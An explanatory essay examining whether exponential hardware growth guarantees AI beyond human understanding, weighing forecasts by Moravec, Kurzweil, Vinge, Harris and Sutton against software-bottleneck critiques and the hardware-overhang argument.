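# Does exponential growth in computing power guarantee AI beyond human understanding?

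## The argument from hardware growth and the premises it leaves out

The argument from hardware growth, in its shortest form, is that computing power grows exponentially, anything that grows exponentially eventually passes every fixed level, and human understanding is such a level, so artificial intelligence (AI) must eventually pass it. People who worry about AI often add that a system so far beyond its makers would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

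Versions of the argument from hardware growth have circulated for decades, usually in discussions of the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, found the argument in the work of the AI researchers Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Its first premise is that hardware will keep improving exponentially until, within several decades, processing power greater than a human brain's is cheap. Its second is that once such processing power is cheap, someone will probably develop the software for human-level and then superhuman AI within another two decades. The argument concludes that there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

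### Compute, exponential growth, capability and power

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that the largest training runs have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If eight billion people each did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

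Exponential growth means growth by a constant factor in each equal period. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. At 1% interest a year, the balance doubles in about 70 years. If a quantity doubles every T years, it reaches L times its present size after T × log₂(L) years. With a doubling time of two years, it grows a thousandfold in about 20 years, a millionfold in about 40 and a billionfold in about 60. The formula gives a finite date for any level, however high, which is much of why the argument seems certain.

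The formula also holds for the bank account, though, which takes about 700 years to grow a thousandfold. Felten points out in his second CITP post that nobody with such an account should expect a "wealth explosion". Exponential growth implies that a quantity will eventually pass any level, but not that it will do so soon.

Moore's law is the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. At that rate, a chip has roughly a thousand times as many transistors after twenty years. People also use the name loosely for all hardware improvement. Felten, for example, gives the law as a doubling of speed and capacity every 18 months, which amounts to a ten-billion-fold increase over fifty years, compared with about 33 million-fold for the two-year version. The compute used for the largest AI models has grown faster than either, about fivefold a year according to Bengio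 and colleagues, because developers buy many more chips as well as better ones.

The remaining two terms are capability and power. Capability is what an AI system can do on tasks, whether or not anyone lets it affect the world. Power is the ability to change the world as one intends, which takes resources, access and time as well as capability. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes, in slides published by the World Bank, that AI can pass the bar exam but that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. To win a case, the system that passed would also need a client, the files and permission to appear in court. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide "intelligence" into capability and power because they think using one word for both has muddled the debate.

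### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument needs this chain:

1. Computing power keeps growing exponentially.
2. It grows far enough before it stops.
3. Someone finds software that turns the computing power into capability.
4. Capability keeps rising with compute and has no ceiling near the human level.
5. Capability at that level is beyond human understanding.
6. Such capability gives power.

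Premises 1 to 5 lead to the conclusion that people could not understand the AI. Premise 6 is needed only to conclude that the AI would also be dangerous. People who give the short form of the argument state just premise 1, which is the only premise purely about hardware.

Premise 2 depends on how minds and programs work as well as on hardware, because "far enough" means as much compute as a very capable AI requires. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, describes a 1992 workshop where some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66. The premise is necessary because physics does not allow endless growth. The philosopher David Chalmers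 grants this in *The Singularity* (2010), but replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so there could be a great deal of room above them.

Premise 3 concerns inventors, because somebody has to work out how to make a fast computer intelligent. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) sets out a similar argument from Moore's law to an "intelligence explosion" and reports that critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to human-level AI.

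Premise 4 relates capability to compute, and it can fail in two ways. Each further gain in capability might take more compute than the last (diminishing returns), or capability might level off at a ceiling that more compute can't raise (saturation). The premise also depends on what is supposed to rise. Chalmers assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, and he treats speed as a separate matter, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts a thousand times faster does not count as more intelligent. Some defenders of the singularity instead expect the rise to come from AI systems that design better AI systems, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the growth assumptions behind this idea lack support.

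Premise 5 compares the AI with the people trying to follow it. How much it asks for depends on what "understanding" means.

Premise 6 is about the AI's surroundings. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions under which people might lose control of an AI system: it has capabilities that could undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm. A customer service chatbot lacks opportunities that a system with access to cloud computing has. Only the first condition concerns capability. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, dkalish says this step is the main point on which they disagree with people who expect superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks). Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor,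 those people treat more capable models as more powerful ones almost by definition.

### Three senses of "incomprehensible"

An AI system can be beyond human understanding in at least three ways.

People may be unable to predict what an advanced AI will do. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as being unable to foresee precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, even when one knows its final goals. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its next move, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it did. So a system's builders can be fairly confident of the result without being able to predict each step.

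People may also be unable to explain how an AI works inside. A companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019), gives the example of a neural network that decides on mortgage applications from a hundred facts about each applicant. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many internal connections. A complete explanation of a decision would list all hundred facts and every connection strength, which wouldn't help anyone understand it. Naming only the one or two facts that counted most would be inaccurate, since the other facts also contributed and the network might have decided differently without them. Present-day models already have this problem. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, partly because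 the models have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and spread information widely across them.

Finally, people might be unable to understand the system's reasoning even if someone explained it to them. Yampolskiy compares them to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and is told about a seed and an egg, because the child wouldn't understand an explanation involving DNA.

Any one of the three can be true without the others. Suppose a chess program makes a queen sacrifice that no one watching predicted. If the program then shows that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves, a competent player can follow the proof, although the network that chose the move may be as opaque as before. Premise 5 can therefore be fairly modest if the claim is only that very capable AI will surprise people, but it must be much stronger if the claim is that no human could follow the AI's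 reasons.

### Guaranteed, likely or possible

The argument's conclusion can also be stated at three strengths, which are easy to confuse. Saying that AI beyond human understanding is guaranteed requires certainty about every premise. Saying that it is likely requires that the premises are probably all true together. If each of the six had, for illustration, a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. Saying that it is possible requires only that nothing rules out all six being true.

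Even if the argument has a gap, its conclusion could still be true, because AI might go beyond human understanding by another route. Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive, but in 2010 he still put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at more than one half.

Published versions of the argument differ in how strong a claim they make. Shulman and Sandberg's summary has "probably" in both its second premise and its conclusion. Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", arguing that competition would defeat any attempt to forbid it. Bengio and colleagues treat as plausible all four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The historical parallel for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly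 from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The parallel for steady progress is Moore's law.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. A claim that it will happen "eventually" sets no date, so a slow decade does not count against it. But the claim assumes that the effort will continue until it reaches its goal, however long that takes. Chip makers must keep improving chips, investors must keep funding them, and no war, law or loss of interest may end the work first. Chalmers makes this assumption explicit by adding two qualifications to each premise. The first is a time limit. Human-level AI will come "before long", meaning within centuries, and each of the two steps from there to superintelligence will follow "soon after", meaning within decades. The second is "absent defeaters",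 where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to prevent the outcome. Chalmers does not think that facts about AI alone can rule these out, so the conclusion is that there will be superintelligence unless a defeater intervenes.

### Why the argument matters for catastrophic risk

Even the weakest version of the claim matters to people who worry about catastrophe. Chalmers lists the end of the human race among the potential dangers of an intelligence explosion, and a cure for all known diseases among its potential benefits. He concludes that even a small chance of such an explosion is reason to think about how to influence it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports that more than 133,000 people, including leading AI researchers, have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action to prevent the uncontrolled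 development of superintelligence. It also notes that surveys of AI researchers do not establish that superintelligence will come, only that a significant fraction of them take the possibility seriously. A panel of independent scientists, whose preliminary report the UN (2026) released in July, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

Incomprehensibility makes the worry worse because most ways of keeping a machine safe depend on understanding it in some respect. If engineers cannot predict a system's actions, they cannot approve each one in advance. If they cannot explain how it works, they have trouble inspecting it for hidden faults. If they cannot follow its reasons, they have to accept its advice on trust or do without it.

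The choice of premise also affects what governments should monitor. If hardware growth were enough to produce dangerous AI, a regulator could track the danger by counting chips. Bengio and colleagues describe governance approaches that already use the amount of training compute to decide which risk management requirements apply. Such a threshold works to the extent that capability follows training compute and danger follows capability. It would miss a system that became dangerous because its software improved or someone gave it wider access.

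## The case that growing computing power leads past human understanding

Vinge based his forecast of superhuman intelligence by 2030 on the progress of computer hardware, which by 1993 had followed what he called "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Better hardware would help along three routes: AI programs, computer networks that become intelligent as a whole, and links between people and computers so close that the two together count as superhuman. The forecast therefore did not depend on any one line of research succeeding.

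Vinge did not think hardware was enough. He expected the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so it would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He claimed that the singularity will happen if it can, but he also described how it might prove impossible. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believe, hardware might stop improving well short of the brain's power, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated chips. The world would then have very powerful computers that never "wake up".

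### Moravec's comparison with the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing speed needed to match the brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already programmed computers to do much the same job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled this up to 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected machines of that speed to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

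Moravec checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two players were about equal. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were ten times as powerful as estimated, one could just as easily say that Kasparov used a three-hundredth of it.

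Moravec's evidence that hardware drives progress came mostly from robotics. With a million instructions a second, a computer could follow a white line. With 10 million it could track patches of grey in a moving picture, and with 100 million it could follow a road. Moravec also argued that the field started slowly because researchers lacked computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers had so little money that their programs still ran at about a million instructions a second. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

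The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need fast computers. They had chosen problems where they thought progress depended on how much a program knew, and faster machines might not help there. Moravec replied that computer power was "the pacing factor" at the time, but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines.

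Moravec gave the example of 1,000 researchers who reach human-level AI in year 20, when their ordinary computers become fast enough. Firing all but ten and buying supercomputers for the rest would provide fast enough hardware by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, since "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". In his account, then, faster hardware brings human-level AI sooner only if enough people are experimenting with it.

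Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary widely. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled putting it at 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s, 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 article, counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10^16.

This uncertainty affects the predicted date less than one might expect, which is a strength of the argument. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, a hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by less than seven years. With doubling every two years, the shift is about 13 years. In the 1980s Moravec forecast 10^13 operations a second for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement to ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but his date was still about 2030 because prices had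 meanwhile fallen faster than before.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec's forecast needed computing to keep getting cheaper for another thirty years, but any one way of building computers eventually reaches its limits. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) addressed this problem by looking at price-performance, the amount of calculation a fixed sum of money buys, across the twentieth century.

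Kurzweil plotted the computing power per dollar of 49 calculators and computers built with five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Each technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens. Whenever one flattened, engineers moved to another, and computing power per dollar kept rising. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. He did not expect physical limits to matter in this century.

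The usual objection to extrapolating exponential growth is that it runs out of resources, as rabbits in a new country breed until they run short of food. Kurzweil's history is a good reply, because it shows computing power continuing to grow after particular technologies had reached their limits. *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of updates on his work, includes his more recent estimate that computing power for the same money had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, which is about 56 doublings, or one about every 18 months. But four changes of technology are a small sample and cannot guarantee that the next will come on time. The graphics chips on sale in 2023 were still silicon integrated circuits.

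Kurzweil explains the trend by feedback, in which better computers help engineers to design better computers. In the equations, V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, has the clearest version:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

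In the first equation, computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W). In the second, the speed at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to how much there already is. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially at the same rate.

Kurzweil then adds N, the money spent on computing, which has also grown exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to total computing, N × V, then dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth and uses it to explain why the doubling time shrank from three years to one.

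These results depend on the assumption that twice as much computing produces new knowledge twice as fast. If it produced knowledge only √2 times as fast, because engineers had already made the easy improvements, the first pair of equations would make W grow roughly with the square of time, which eventually falls far behind any exponential growth. The model also has no term for intelligence, since W is only knowledge of how to build computers. Even if the equations are exactly right, they support only one of the argument's premises, that computing power keeps growing.

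### One brain for $1,000

To put dates on the trend, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its parts. It has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^3 connections, and each connection does about 200 calculations a second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

Kurzweil expected computing power equal to one human brain to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. By about 2049, he expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of ten billion brains. The later dates extend the argument past human level, because a machine matching one person would not itself stop the price of computing from falling.

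The 2023 forecast was too optimistic, but by how much depends on how one counts. The RTX 4090, a top-end NVIDIA graphics card, is a fair chip to test it on. The blogger Cameron Reilly prices it at about 3,000 Australian dollars, or roughly 2,000 US dollars. Kurzweil's prices are in constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,700 in 2023, so the card alone comes close to the budget for the whole computer.

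The card has several speeds because a chip can do more calculations a second when it stores each number less precisely. A 32-bit number can take over four billion values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. The table compares NVIDIA's peak speeds with three estimates for the brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the highest estimate, 10^19, for simulating every neuron and connection in detail.

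| Precision | Calculations a second | Share of Moravec's estimate (10^14) | Share of Kurzweil's 2001 estimate (2 × 10^16) | Share of the detailed estimate (10^19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 | 0.8 | 1/240 | 1/120,000 |
| 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^14 | 6.6 | 1/30 | 1/15,000 |
| 4-bit | 1.3 × 10^15 | 13 | 1/15 | 1/7,600 |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 2.6 × 10^15 | 26 | 1/8 | 1/3,800 |

Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reports that, on Kurzweil's own later data, $1,000 of computing in 2023 fell about a hundredfold short of 10^16 calculations a second. The 32-bit row matches this. But from 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's curve assumed the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. The low-precision rows are therefore a fairer test, and in those the card had between a thirtieth and an eighth of the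 brain's computing power. If price-performance doubles every two years, the hardware will arrive six to ten years later than Kurzweil forecast. By Moravec's estimate it arrived on time, although his figure is for a general-purpose computer and a graphics chip is more specialised.

An error of ten years hardly matters to the claim that AI will eventually exceed people, but it matters much more to Kurzweil's later dates. An exponential forecast can tolerate a large error in its target, but not in its growth rate. Between 2001 and 2045, doubling every year multiplies computing power by about 18 trillion, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 4 million. In 2005, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s. Letters from Prometheus gives 10^15 or 10^16 as much more likely, which is at least ten billion times less.

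Kurzweil's other forecasts have a similar record. According to the same article, volunteers from the forum LessWrong judged 24% of his 1999 predictions for 2019 accurate and 67% false. Many of his predictions for 2009 had failed when the volunteers first checked them in 2012 but had come true by 2020, so he often predicted the right changes but expected them too early.

### Where the software would come from

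Kurzweil calls hardware as powerful as the brain "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI. His main plan for the software is to copy the brain's design. Researchers would scan a frozen brain slice by slice or, from about 2030, send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one. They would then write programs that work the same way. Kurzweil argues that the design can't be too complicated, because the human genome holds only about a billion bytes and most of that is repetition, which leaves about 100 million bytes for the brain's initial design. An early success was Lloyd Watts's computer model of part of the brain's hearing system, which could locate and identify sounds.

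The size of the genome limits the length of the brain's design, but a short design can still be very hard to work out. The genome also leaves out everything a person learns, which by Kurzweil's own estimate makes the brain more than ten million times more complex than the genome.

Another of Kurzweil's predictions came closer to what happened. He expected computers to be able to read by the 2010s and then to work through all the world's literature. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text, and developers built them without having to scan a brain.

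Moravec expected the software to come from trial and error. In reply to Hanson, he argued that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including failures, and that engineers had already made much of the same progress.

Kurzweil and Moravec both thought that machines that equalled people would soon outdo them. Kurzweil's reason was that computers are faster, have perfect memories and can copy a skill to a billion other computers, whereas someone who learns French cannot copy the knowledge into a friend's head. He expected progress to become too fast for ordinary people to follow, though he also expected people to merge with their machines and understand much more. Moravec thought programmers would lose track of a program sooner, when it was running and had filled its memory with details "too voluminous for them to grasp".

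### Harris's argument from continued progress

In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris argues from three assumptions. They are that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, that people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. If all three are true, he says, the speed of progress makes no difference: "We don't need exponential progress. We just need to keep going." He thinks intelligence is so valuable that only something like a nuclear war or an asteroid could stop people from improving their machines.

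Harris also thinks speed alone could put a machine beyond human understanding. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than the brain's, so a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week. Vinge would call such a machine only weakly superhuman, but people would still struggle to keep up with what it had done.

The trouble with "keep going" is that something can rise for ever without reaching a given level. Suppose AI gains half a unit of capability in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on:

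1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...

After n years, total progress is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which rises every year but never reaches 1. If the limit of human understanding is at 2, AI never gets there, even though it improves every year.

Progress can slow every year and still grow without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows this way if one term is added each year. It passes 10 in year 12,367 and 20 after about 272 million years. Harris's argument therefore requires that the yearly gains not shrink too fast. For the conclusion to matter to anyone alive today, they must shrink very slowly or not at all.

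Harris could reply that the human brain is itself a physical system, so no law of nature can keep machines below its level. It would also be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at the highest level possible. That is a good reason to think a machine that exceeds people is possible. But the series describes what researchers actually achieve, and they might spend centuries improving a method whose limit is too low without discovering a better one.

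Each time progress in one computing technology leveled off, engineers found a new one. But even a series of new methods has a ceiling if each adds only half as much as the one before. Hardware gains sped up over the twentieth century, but neither that record nor Harris's three assumptions establish whether AI methods behave the same way.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gives the best-known answer to that question in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more compute have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject, "and by a large margin". Researchers do better in the short run by building in their own knowledge, because computers don't improve much during a typical research project. Over a longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and the methods that can use it overtake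 the others.

Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on searching huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to teach computers how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced programs that people had designed to look for edges and simple shapes.

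Sutton makes a stronger case than Moravec or Kurzweil did for the premise that someone will turn compute into capability. If he is right, researchers need only search and learning, the two methods that he says "seem to scale arbitrarily", and enough compute to run them. They wouldn't have to copy the brain or work out how people think.

The lesson also bears more directly on human understanding than the hardware trend does. Sutton calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to build in only the methods for discovering them. If the most capable systems are the ones that learn their knowledge instead of having it built in, it is not surprising that their makers have trouble finding out what the systems have learned.

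Sutton's four success stories could be a biased sample, but the encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies that support him. One reviewed 20 years of papers from a computer vision conference and found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. The other compared ways of improving reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and found that general techniques for stable learning did significantly better than specialised ones. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that compute plus general methods "keeps winning", but asks where the limits are. Sutton's examples are all tasks where it is easy to tell whether the program succeeded. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech program gets the words right or wrong. These examples are weaker evidence about tasks such as running a company, where feedback is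 slow and people disagree about what counts as success.

Large language models have been the main test of the lesson since 2019. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that people have used the essay to justify building ever larger models, and that such models have performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agrees that search and learning, which researchers used to call "weak methods", have "just totally won", and says he was surprised by how well neural networks handle language.

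But Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They use enormous amounts of compute, but they learn from text that people wrote, which is a way of putting in human knowledge, and there is only so much text on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

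Sutton's "bitter lesson" is hard to use for prediction. If language models keep improving, people can credit computing power. If they level off and something else replaces them, Sutton will say that human knowledge held them back. The line between imitating people and learning from experience is already blurred in mathematics, where a model can also learn by trying to solve problems and finding out which answers are correct.

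Sutton told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years. He still thinks that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity, but for reasons unrelated to the price of compute: no government can impose a common plan on the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time.

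Sutton also doesn't think compute removes the need for new ideas. "You need fancy algorithms," he told Sequoia Capital, as long as they improve with more compute. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop such algorithms. The first problem they are tackling is that present-day networks tend to overwrite what they have already learned when they learn from one new example at a time. Javed says the missing piece is an algorithm.

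## The case that software, not hardware, sets the pace

Critics of the argument from hardware growth have long said that the field of AI lacks the right algorithms. "Focusing on raw computing power misses the point entirely," the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in the book *Human Compatible*, quoted in The Next Web's review *Human Compatible* (2020). Running a flawed algorithm on a faster computer just gives the wrong answer sooner. Russell thought that nobody yet knew how to make a machine really intelligent, even with a computer the size of the universe.

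The objection clearly holds for a payroll program that adds up the wrong column, since its total will be wrong on any computer. It holds less clearly for programs whose answers depend on how much they can calculate. A chess program that looks four moves ahead may miss a trap that it would see at eight, and a neural network that trains for longer usually makes fewer mistakes. A faster machine can turn a wrong answer from these programs into a right one, which is why Sutton could find so many cases where more computing power had brought better results, though someone had to invent the programs first.

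Russell does give hardware a role, because faster machines shorten experiments and let researchers try more ideas. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, a podcast interview, he describes hardware and algorithms as "chicken and egg". Between about 2010 and 2012, researchers saw that convolutional neural networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, could recognise objects much better than earlier programs, although they took weeks to train. That gave engineers a reason to develop hardware to speed up these networks. But Russell calls it "nonsense" to extrapolate machine speeds to a particular year, such as 2029, when machines will supposedly have more power than the whole human race.

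### The first-step fallacy and the complexity brake

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised another kind of extrapolation, from what AI programs can already do to what they will eventually do. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit it when they treat a limited early success as the first step towards human-level AI, although nobody knows whether more progress of the same kind would lead there.

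Russell gives an example of a misleading success. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, programs reached 98% accuracy, while people who had practised for weeks managed about 95%. Researchers at MIT then found that in many cases a program did just as well with only a few pixels from the edge of the picture, which showed none of the object. It had learned which backgrounds go with which objects. More compute might have raised its score further without making it any better at recognizing the objects themselves.

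Dreyfus went further and argued in 2012 that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI. That is hard to maintain now. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Successes on such different tasks are more than a first step, but they don't settle whether the same methods lead to superintelligence.

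Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the software would likely come slowly, in response to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because researchers have barely begun.

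Allen and Greaves thought a "complexity brake" made such an acceleration unlikely. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each advance tends to be harder than the last. Faster computers don't remove this difficulty as long as people have to do the understanding.

In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that the two had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He repeated his point that the genome is too small to hold a very complicated design for the brain, and added that scientists underestimate exponential progress because they are absorbed in their next problem. His example was the Human Genome Project, which had sequenced about 1% of the genome halfway through, when critics expected the rest to take centuries. But 1% is less than seven doublings from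 100%, and the project finished on time. The comparison with the brain isn't very close, because geneticists who had sequenced 1% of the genome knew how much was left and that the same method would work on it, while nobody can say what percentage of the brain neuroscientists understand.

Kurzweil had better evidence about software. He cited mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. That is a 43-million-fold improvement, with a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and about 43,000 from better algorithms. Software can therefore advance much faster than hardware, at least on a problem that mathematicians can state exactly.

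In an objection close to Allen and Greaves's, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that designing a machine more intelligent than people would require a complete psychology of the human mind. Chalmers replied that a detailed enough physical copy of a brain could work without much theory, and that artificial evolution or machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. Developers built language models with machine learning, so the complexity brake on neuroscience didn't slow their work.

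### Hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that if software arrives later than hardware, AI will come late but suddenly. In their talk presenting the idea, they allowed 30 years to get from cheap hardware to human-level AI, followed by a further step to an intelligence explosion.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg finds it "pretty plausible" that Moore's law will make powerful hardware cheap, by 2040 for example, and "moderately plausible" that an intelligence explosion would follow human-level AI. The step from cheap hardware to human-level AI has the weakest support. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often produced bigger jumps. When he wrote, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

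Sandberg suspected that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that people must take one after another. For example, researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. If that is right, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people can do in ten. Progress would be slow and intermittent, and better chips would do little to speed it up.

If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI appears about as soon as the largest computers can run it. Its makers can barely afford one copy and must wait for more hardware before they can run many. If software is the constraint, computers keep improving while researchers look for the right program. By the time they find it, there is more computing power than the new AI needs, which is called a hardware overhang. If the software comes 20 years after the hardware is ready, and the computing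 power a project can afford doubles every two years, the project can run 2^10, or 1,024, copies on the first day. After a delay of 40 years, it can run about a million. It could also use the spare hardware to run fewer copies faster.

Sandberg therefore thinks it is hard to argue consistently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. He also thinks a late singularity would be more dangerous than an early one. After decades of disappointment, most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AI safe, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to cut corners. He considers preparing institutions for an unexpected breakthrough, or even slowing Moore's law, but doubts many people would guard against something that seemed so unlikely.

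A delay doesn't increase the number of AIs a project can run in any given year. In the example, the project can afford 1,024 copies in year 20 whether hardware or software was the constraint. If hardware was, people have had 20 years to get used to a growing number of AIs, whereas if software was, they have had no warning.

Sandberg's explanation for slow software also casts some doubt on the intelligence explosion that is supposed to follow. If 10,000 human researchers can't do in a year what 1,000 can do in ten, adding a thousand AI researchers may not speed things up much either. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would avoid part of the problem, because it could work through a long chain of ideas quickly, but it would still have to wait for experiments. So the overhang makes a sudden jump in the number or speed of AIs likely, but whether an intelligence explosion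 follows depends on how much AI can speed up AI research.

Chess provides a measured example of an overhang. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke found that the modern program Stockfish, running on a 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994, reaches the rating that Deep Blue needed to beat Kasparov. Desktop computers were therefore powerful enough to play at world-champion level three years before Deep Blue won, but no one had the software. hippke estimates that better chess algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of about a hundred, equivalent to ten years of hardware progress.

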